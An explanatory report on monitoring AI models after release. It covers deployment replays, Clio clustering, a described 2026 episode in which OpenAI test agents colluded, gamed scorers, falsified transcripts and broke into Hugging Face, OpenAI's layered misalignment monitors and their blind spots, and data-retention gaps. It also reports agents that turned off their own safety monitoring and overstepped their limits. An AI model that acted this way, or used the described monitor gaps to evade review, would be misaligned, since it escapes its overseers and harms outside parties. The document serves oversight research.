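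OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7. The audit would also have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. It was the only new form of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. But OpenAI ran this check after it knew about the problem, and the behaviour was fairly common.

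Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also report a large error in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, their predictions were on average no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The method did better when behaviour changed a lot, beating that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

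Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences are especially hard to avoid with agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. Because letting an unreleased model act on live systems during a test would be dangerous, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of outside services. OpenAI then tested whether a separate model could tell real sessions from simulated ones. That model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, about as often as if it were guessing.

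OpenAI has since described comparing models by replaying a fixed set of conversations with each one. Ordinary monitoring makes models difficult to compare because users and tasks change at the same time as the model.

### When models reason about the test

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about tests or oversight. In a separate study that compared fixed tests with production, OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one might expect such models to behave better in tests.

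OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, an agent asked to repair a database might see a warning not to touch one of its tables. If it interprets the test as measuring whether it can finish the job, it may treat the warning as an obstacle to get around, while in real work it may treat it as a real warning. This example is a guess at how the effect might arise. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

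The finding makes test scores harder to interpret, since a test can overstate a danger as well as understate it. Developers have to compare tests with production for each kind of behaviour, rather than assume that real behaviour is always somewhat worse, and the results may change with the next model.

Models seem less likely to recognize a test when it replays real chats. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. But OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal a replay, and that newer models are better at spotting them.

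Observing models in production also has limits. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, the developer doesn't learn what the model would have done next. OpenAI also points out that its internal traffic reflects how its researchers work, so the results may not apply to other users.

### One dangerous conversation among millions

The main objection to searching for patterns is that a catastrophe may begin with a single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues themselves say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

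Clustering can miss a small number of dangerous conversations. Suppose a developer sorts a day's 100 million conversations into 10,000 clusters of equal size, and the 10 dangerous ones all fall into a cluster of virus homework. They don't get their own cluster because 10 conversations hardly affect the total that *k*-means reduces. If the model that titles the cluster is given a random 50 of its 10,000 summaries, there is about a 5% chance that they include any of the 10. The cluster's average concern score wouldn't reveal them either, since it would be only 1.004 if the 10 scored 5 and all the others scored 1. Working from a sample makes detection even less likely, because a random million of the day's conversations would contain none of the 10 about 90% of the time.

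The developer could rank clusters by their highest score instead, but she would again be judging conversations one at a time, with the false alarms that produces. She could also narrow the search first, as Anthropic did when it selected conversations about US politics before running Clio. If she clusters only the 100,000 or so conversations that a biology classifier flags, dangerous ones are about a thousand times more common. But she has to name biology as a risk first, so the search can reveal only unexpected dangers within biology.

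The objection is weaker for dangers that develop slowly. OpenAI expects someone building a biological weapon to need help for weeks or months, so a summary of that person's whole account would draw on many conversations. A jailbreak that spreads among many users could form a visible cluster before anyone uses it to cause a catastrophe, much as the shared role-play prompt did. New abilities may also show up in harmless uses first, as the agent software did in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about the higher prompt limit. A search for fast-growing clusters might have caught that change early, but it would not stop an attacker who needed only one answer.

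Replays can also miss rare failures by the model. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that gives 100 million answers a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 500 times a day.

OpenAI therefore also has AI agents search for rare failures, changing the task and trying again after each response. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. This search can find failures that no sample of normal traffic would contain, but it can't show how often they happen in real use. It also tests only the situations the agents create.

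### What privacy protections hide

A weapons classifier checks conversations for a defined danger, but an open-ended search also summarises the medical worries and business plans of people nobody suspects of anything. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this invasive and trust AI assistants less as a result. The civil society experts they consulted also raised the question of government access to the data.

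To protect privacy, Anthropic shows analysts only descriptions of large groups of conversations. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% in the first summaries, and the audit found no such information in the final cluster descriptions. A language model performed the audit. It classified 98% of a difficult test set correctly.

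These results are good for ordinary use, but they carry no mathematical guarantee. Clio's free-text descriptions make it difficult to apply formal methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives the example of removing clusters with fewer than 50 chats. An attacker might get around such a minimum by opening many accounts and submitting dozens of fake conversations on the same subject as one real person's. The cluster would then be large enough to keep, and its description might reveal something about its only real member, a risk that an audit of normal traffic wouldn't test for.

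A minimum group size also hides the people a developer most needs to find. If the user of the study-help app spread his questions over five accounts and those questions formed their own cluster, Clio would delete the cluster for being too small. Anthropic avoids this by switching off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety. It can also trace the results of those runs to individual accounts.

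The argument that aggregation protects users applies to Anthropic's general research on how people use Claude, but much less to its search for dangerous users. Privacy in that search depends mainly on limiting access to a few authorised staff. The summaries that Sumers and colleagues describe follow the same access rules as the original conversations. This is a reasonable compromise if Anthropic enforces the rules, but users have to trust that it does.

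These searches exclude some conversations. Anthropic excludes certain accounts from Clio even for safety work, including trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their inputs and outputs. OpenAI's chat replays used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from apps built on OpenAI's models and any conversation with an attached file. The replays would therefore have missed a new behaviour that appears only when a model reads attached files.

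Privacy also keeps outside researchers from repeating the work on real traffic. OpenAI tested whether these researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a chatbot, but OpenAI has not shown that public data would work as well for agents.

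## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the monitoring of agents

A chatbot's answer does harm only when a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

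The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The set included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and some of these may be impossible. METR found that agents stuck on such tasks often looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

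### What a monitor of agents has to read

A chat consists almost entirely of a question and an answer. In these tests, the agent received an approved hacking exercise and returned a short piece of data. A classifier that read only those two texts couldn't have distinguished an agent that solved its exercise from one that broke into another company along the way. To tell them apart, a monitor needs records of what the agent did between receiving the exercise and returning the data.

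Tool calls, the commands and requests an agent sends to other programs, show each action it takes. They are probably the most useful record, but an agent may be able to tamper with them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Each falsification was small, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers and not just the scorer. Still, a monitor that reads only a falsified transcript cannot correct it.

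Network logs show which machines an agent contacted, but rarely why the agent contacted them. They are harder to falsify if the developer collects them outside the agent's environment. A hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design, so the developer also needs a list of the systems the test is allowed to contact. Even then, an agent can send its requests through another company's service, and the log will show that service instead of the real target.

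The agents also used Hugging Face users' login credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. A login with a valid credential looks like the owner's, so a monitor needs to know which agent used the credential and whether that agent had permission. This is difficult when credentials are shared. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for one internal service, so they looked like a single user, just as thousands of students on the study-help app look like one customer.

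Messages between agents matter because a single transcript may not contain the plan. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. A monitor that read only one of those runs might have seen just a modest technical task. The agents left their messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, so developers also have to look for communication in places where there shouldn't be any.

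Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, is the closest thing a monitor has to evidence of intent. METR describes agents that joined the attack even though their reasoning acknowledged that it went beyond their assigned task. From network logs alone, a monitor couldn't tell whether those agents had joined knowingly or by mistake.

All these records are expensive to read. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, though some of the credits paid for experiments. Clio cost well under a cent per chat. The researchers also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the attack.

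A developer who can't read everything closely could start with the agents that have spent longest on tasks no model has solved. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

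### An internal test without misalignment monitors

The attack began in an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers but with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

The incident is relevant to monitoring after release, even though the model was unreleased, because it involved real servers belonging to Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the incident to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight. A developer's own use of a model is part of its total use, and monitoring that leaves it out may have the worst coverage where the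 models are newest and the safeguards weakest.

The Spanish-language site Diario TI reports that OpenAI has admitted its misalignment monitors, which look for behaviour such as deception and unauthorised action, were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI had used chain-of-thought monitoring mostly for internal coding work. The alerts it did receive came from conventional monitoring of its computer systems.

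OpenAI's later checks suggest that the safeguards it uses for customers would have helped. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Using the instructions and software from OpenAI's public coding agent could cut attacks on systems outside the test to less than 1% of their earlier rate. OpenAI also says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers, but this is weaker evidence because a hacking classifier would presumably also flag agents that stuck to the exercise.

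OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers. It wanted to measure how well the models could hack, and blocking their attempts would have spoiled the result. But that reason applies only to blocking, and asynchronous monitoring doesn't interrupt the agent, so OpenAI could have monitored the same tests without lowering the models' scores.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who noticed | What followed |
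|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent uses a message board during training; agents access the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | Agents scan the research network for open connections | A cybersecurity tool, then on-call staff | Staff trace the scan to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
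| 5 July | The package service has failed under heavy agent activity | OpenAI's monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI takes the service offline and restricts it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | The attack continues |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | Hugging Face | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
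| 19 July | Unusual use of identities in OpenAI's research systems | A cybersecurity tool | OpenAI investigates and stops the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files match ones stolen from Hugging Face | Both companies | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment |

*Dates and events reported by OpenAI.*

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents, and told the public the following day (OpenAI, 2026). The attack itself never triggered an alert at OpenAI. An alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside the company's own network, and responders at first saw no link to Hugging Face. They found the link because the agents had stored Hugging Face credentials on an outside service. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI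 server. If the agents had done nothing conspicuous on 19 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

The alert on 27 June was the best early opportunity to intervene. The tool worked, and staff correctly traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, but they let the run continue. They may have regarded the alert as a benign positive, an easy mistake when the approved activity is hacking. A stopping rule set in advance could have prevented this. For example, OpenAI could have required staff to stop any test in which supposedly isolated agents communicated, even if the messages looked harmless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

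OpenAI didn't stop the attack while it was happening. METR found that the agents' activity died down after many runs ended on 12 July, for reasons its researchers couldn't establish. Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it moved quickly, and by 23 July it reported that all work with this family of research models had stopped. But six days later, staff found another version of the model still in light use. This shows why a developer needs the full records that O'Brien and colleagues recommended, even for models it uses only internally.

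Other incidents took longer to come to light. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* mentions that OpenAI has also reported agents hacking into or meddling with US government websites. Agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the government health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, in June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August and told the government in September. Legal deadlines such as California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, so they can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting.

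### From one monitor to four layers

In March 2026, OpenAI described a simpler system for monitoring its internal coding agents. One model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agents' conversations, including their chain of thought and tool calls. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* reports that the system had analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 led to moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored.

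The 99.9% coverage figure applied only to internal coding traffic, so it excluded ExploitGym, which was a research workload. Coverage of coding traffic may also have been lower by the summer. METR's *Updates* page describes a three-week stress test in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Diario TI reports that OpenAI may have failed to review about 10% of the traffic it meant to monitor from its coding agent, Codex, between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent that kept working could postpone the review indefinitely. The test covered the version in use up to 21 July, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems.

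OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a much larger system. Its first checks use little computing power, and later ones use more on fewer cases. Some workloads skip a layer of checks, according to NDTV Profit.

| Layer | What it examines | What it does | Work that skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal state | Flags anything that might be a problem; a random 5% of unflagged traffic also goes to the next layer | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, which go straight to layer 1 |
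| 1: model reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised action and manipulation of tests | None reported |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's available history and the purpose of the test | Reconstructs events and can run code; one version looks for security incidents, another for behaviour worth studying | None reported |
| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, other system records and past incidents | Compares them with the agent's transcript and decides whether to alert a person | Less sensitive workloads, where the layer 2 security investigator can alert staff directly |

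*Details from NDTV Profit and Diario TI. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts.*

Work that skips layer 0 gets closer scrutiny, because the model reviewer checks it whether or not a probe has flagged it. Skipping layer 3 weakens monitoring. If an agent falsifies its transcript, the first three layers may work from the same false record, while comparing the transcript with network logs could reveal the mismatch.

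OpenAI includes the random 5% because it is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample lets the company look for actions the probes missed, though each missed action has only a one in 20 chance of being included. It also adds a lot of review work. If a service had a million agent actions a day and the probes flagged 2% of them, the reviewer would get 20,000 flagged actions and 49,000 random ones from the rest.

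The reviewer now runs on frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, which would stop a busy agent from postponing its review.

OpenAI has also expanded what it monitors. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It says it also monitors most workloads of other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports broader monitoring that covers most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments with tools. Under these rules, a misalignment monitor would have covered the ExploitGym tests.

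### Getting an alert to someone who can act

High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is switched on. In August, OpenAI also said it expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run.

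OpenAI's August plan also called for the most severe alerts to page staff at any hour. By late October, according to Diario TI, false alarms still prevented this for most workloads. Only alerts from frontier training could page staff at night. Alerts from other work paged staff only during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging was off.

These limits could matter more than a few minutes' delay in detection. ExploitGym is an evaluation, so an alert from it at 6 p.m. on a Friday might not page anyone until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, which would help on weekends. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. In November, OpenAI listed a new tool called Control Room, for tracking and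 stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

### A replay and a live case

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also strengthened the monitors after studying this same incident, which involved hundreds of agents and thousands of messages. A single agent that left fewer traces would be a harder test.

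The replay also can't show what staff would have done with those 30 hours. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, they had a genuine alert and decided not to stop the run.

A live case in September provides better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. The incident involved DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the training run was still under way at that point. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment.

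An eighteen-minute response is fast enough to interrupt many attacks. In the cloud intrusion that Anthropic described, the attackers needed about three hours to gain full control. But the September incident happened in frontier training, the only work where alerts can wake staff at any hour, so it doesn't show how fast OpenAI would respond elsewhere. It is also a single success, and any escape that the monitors missed wouldn't be in the record.

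OpenAI has not published detection rates that would put these two results in context. It says monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on the other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Much of this system depends on chain of thought. A monitor can easily catch a model that writes that it is going to cheat, but if the model cheats without mentioning it, the monitor has only its actions to examine. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and measures it during training and before deployment.

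Training can easily make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. If a model gets a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it can learn to keep misbehaving without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI has observed this effect, so when a training example triggers a misalignment monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. The monitoring is asynchronous, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation to finish.

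This protects the monitor's evidence, but it can leave the bad behaviour unpunished. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack for succeeding through unauthorised exploration of its environment, and that such exploration became more common during at least one training run. The company plans to discourage misbehaviour with separate reward models, which score a model's conduct during training. This could work if the scores don't also teach the model to hide its reasoning, which is difficult to confirm without a monitor that wasn't used in training.

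The flags are useful even if they don't change the reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking them throughout a training run to decide whether to continue, modify or pause it. OpenAI discovered the rise in unauthorised exploration only when it reviewed the research model's reasoning after the attack. If it had tracked such flags at the time, it might have had a warning before the model reached ExploitGym.

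OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. If this continues, the model reviewer will become less reliable, and OpenAI will have to rely more on activation probes, tool calls and network logs. Those sources provide better evidence that an agent contacted a forbidden server than that it was planning to.

Agents can also interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened or switched off misalignment monitoring during two internal coding tasks. OpenAI responded by making its monitoring harder to disable, and is assessing whether its agents generally tend to evade it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company also promised more reviews and stricter safety requirements, but did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.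 OpenAI now publishes such cases under a scheme introduced in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

### Agents that customers run

OpenAI uses an adapted version of the system for some agents outside the company. It covers tool use by models that cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Where the software supports it, the monitor can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Unlike the internal system, this version doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers.

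The customer therefore has to do much of the work that OpenAI's security staff do internally. A large bank may have a team that can investigate an alert immediately, but a freelancer who has left an agent running overnight may not see it until morning. An automatic pause would still limit the damage in that case.

Coverage also depends on which interface the customer uses. The monitoring covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's newer main interface for developers, the Responses API, but not through the older one, Chat Completions. Even on the Responses API, OpenAI honours its zero data retention agreements, which can reduce the context available for judging an agent's actions.

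## Deployments the developer cannot see

A monitor works only on traffic that passes through it, and a developer doesn't run every copy of her model or keep every conversation. She might offer one capable model in four ways: in her own chat product, through an application programming interface (API) that other companies' software calls, on a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure, and as weights (the model's parameters) that anyone can download. Few developers offer their best model in all four ways, but the study-help user could ask his questions about viruses through any of them.

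*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about a released model into three kinds: who has built the model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Different companies hold each kind, and how much the developer has depends on how the model reaches users.

| Deployment | The developer's records | The cloud host's records | The application maker's records |
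|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat product | Account, payment details, conversations and classifier scores | Computing load | Same as the developer's |
| API | The customer's account; by default, the text for a limited time; the individual user only if the app sends an identifier | Computing load | The user's account, network address and whole conversation |
| Cloud platform | Often no text; perhaps scores from the host's classifiers | The customer's account and bills; for some models, the text | Same as for the API |
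| Downloaded weights | At most, a record of the download | Rented computing, if the user rents any | Whatever it chooses to log; none if the user runs the model himself |

*Author's synthesis, drawing on Stein and Dunlop and on the providers' terms described below.*

Even a closed model can run where its developer can't monitor it. Rao and colleagues report that one participant at NIST's workshops asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks. Another worried about employees who have approved AI tools at work but use personal accounts for some of their questions.

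### What zero data retention removes

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default. These logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. With OpenAI's approval, customers can keep their content out of the logs through one of two options. Under **modified abuse monitoring**, features such as saved conversations may still store the content. **Zero data retention** also stops the API from saving answers for later retrieval, though a few features still store data.

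Under both arrangements, OpenAI's classifiers still check each request in real time, so they can block an explicit question about weapons. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. The exclusion covers customer content, so OpenAI can apparently keep classifier results. It might then know that an account had repeatedly triggered a classifier but be unable to read the requests that did so. As an exception, OpenAI keeps for manual review any images that may show child sexual abuse, under every arrangement.

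The reasons for an exemption are often unrelated to how dangerous a customer's use might be. In January, OpenAI (2026) required API customers who handled American health records to have one of the two arrangements. Customers who want their data stored outside the United States also need approval for special retention terms. A hospital whose staff know more biology than a hobbyist may therefore leave fewer records.

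By November 2026, OpenAI had added three arrangements between full logging and none:

| Arrangement | Where the text goes | Review after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's abuse logs, for up to 30 days | Automated and human |
| Modified abuse monitoring | Not into the abuse logs; some features may store it | None from the abuse logs |
| Zero data retention | Not stored, except by features that don't support the arrangement | None |
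| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | Automated; OpenAI learns the type and severity of a risk |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Automated; human only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Automated and human |

*Terms for API customers described by OpenAI.*

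After giving written notice, OpenAI can make a particular model ineligible for a customer's existing exemption and impose either of the last two. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it reasonably needs the text to investigate or prevent severe risks. This lets OpenAI start keeping records once it suspects someone, but it can't recover earlier conversations.

### Stricter terms for the strongest models

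Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and the matching versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Older Claude models keep their previous terms.

The rule mainly affected businesses that had paid for privacy. It changed little for people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises that staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

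Many businesses still objected. At the start of September, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away from the original rule. Until the replacement is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it.

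Anthropic applies stricter terms to its most capable 2026 models, but some of its largest customers are temporarily exempt. OpenAI has no equivalent rule covering all customers of a model and decides case by case.

### What an investigator loses

Anthropic spent ten days after its first alert mapping the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If the accounts had been under zero data retention, its analysts would have had only the request that raised the alert and anything the group sent afterwards. Without earlier text to show which organisations the group had attacked or what Claude had copied, they would have had trouble warning the victims.

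A 30-day log is also short compared with the projects that worry developers most. If the study-help user asks forty questions at a steady pace over two months and the fortieth sets off an alert, the log still holds only about twenty of them. Anthropic keeps text beyond 30 days if it is part of a safety investigation, but that helps only if something looked suspicious earlier. OpenAI's own agents accessed the Medicare portal in June, and the company found out in August. If they had been a customer's agents, the log might have expired by then.

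Stored text also lets a developer search past traffic. Suppose she discovers on 1 October that a jailbreak has been getting past her classifier since early September. With 30 days of logs, she can run an improved classifier over the old traffic and find the accounts that used the jailbreak. Without logs, she can block it from now on but will never learn who has already used it or for what, so she would have very little to put in an incident report.

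Some patterns survive the loss of the text. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each has a 1% chance, and the chances are independent, 300 variations succeed at least once about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A developer could detect this without storing prompts, by counting how often the classifier flags each account. Counting works much less well against an attacker who splits a project into innocent-looking tasks, because the classifier would flag few of them. Methods that link such tasks by their content, such as Brown and colleagues' clusters, need the text or something derived from it.

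### The cloud host as observer

When a model runs on a cloud platform, the host may be the only company that can keep the prompts and outputs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, has changed its rules on keeping and sharing them. Under an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated classifiers scored the traffic, AWS stored no prompts or outputs, and the model's developer could receive only the classifiers' results. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* terms required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days.

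By November, AWS no longer shared them. AWS's *Data retention* now requires customers of the Fable models to let AWS keep the text for up to 30 days and have its own staff review it if necessary. Customers who refuse get an error instead of an answer. Anthropic doesn't receive the text, and AWS doesn't give developers access to the accounts where Bedrock runs their models.

AWS may be better placed than Anthropic to judge some alerts, since it knows what else the customer rents and could notice if the customer's servers were scanning other companies' networks, but it presumably knows less about the latest ways of jailbreaking Claude. The larger problem is that each company holds only part of the traffic. According to Anthropic, text retained on Google's cloud platform stays with Google. If the man in Bangladesh had divided his 29 accounts among Bedrock, Google's platform and Anthropic's own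 API, no company could have searched the text of all 29.

How much AWS keeps also depends on the model. AWS keeps all traffic from the Fable models, unless the customer is exempt. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS would therefore have a record of a single explicit request about pathogens, but not of most pieces of a carefully divided project. It doesn't keep text from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses.

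These differences can leave gaps in monitoring. Under the June terms, if a safety classifier declined a request to Fable 5, the customer could have Opus 4.8 answer it instead, and Anthropic wouldn't receive that answer. Many of the declined requests would have been false alarms, but they were also the ones an investigator would most want to follow up.

AWS also offers Claude through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. The study-help company might choose between the two services based on price or convenience, but its choice would determine which company could investigate its users.

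Hosts and application makers could pass more information to the developer, but participants in the NIST workshops didn't know when information should move up or down this chain. Stein and Dunlop say that competition and privacy concerns make hosts reluctant to disclose how customers use AI. As a precedent for sharing, they cite British card companies, which continuously give the national statistics office anonymised payment data. Anonymised totals from AI hosts could show a sudden rise in flagged biology requests on one platform, but not who made them. To help identify that person, a host would have to share account details or text after an alert, and its contracts with customers would have to allow it.

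### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't monitor open-weight models centrally because users can run them without the developer's servers, so their questions never reach the developer. O'Brien and colleagues left these models out of their 2023 proposal for this reason. If the developer ships a classifier with the model, users can delete it. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing.

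Some open-weight use passes through companies that could monitor it, because many people would rather pay a host than buy the hardware. But hosts have to choose to monitor. AWS's rule on retaining flagged traffic from OpenAI's models specifically excludes the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. An attacker could also avoid a monitored host by running the same model elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag on a dangerous skill were six months, and a developer found in January that its closed model was giving real help to people designing pathogens, a model with the same ability would be available to download in about July. Monitoring closed models can therefore give warning of what open ones will soon be able to do, which is useful if someone spends those months on defences such as DNA order screening.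 The lag on general tests is a poor guide to the lag on a dangerous skill, because an open model might catch up sooner in virology than in mathematics, or someone might close the gap by training it on specialist data.

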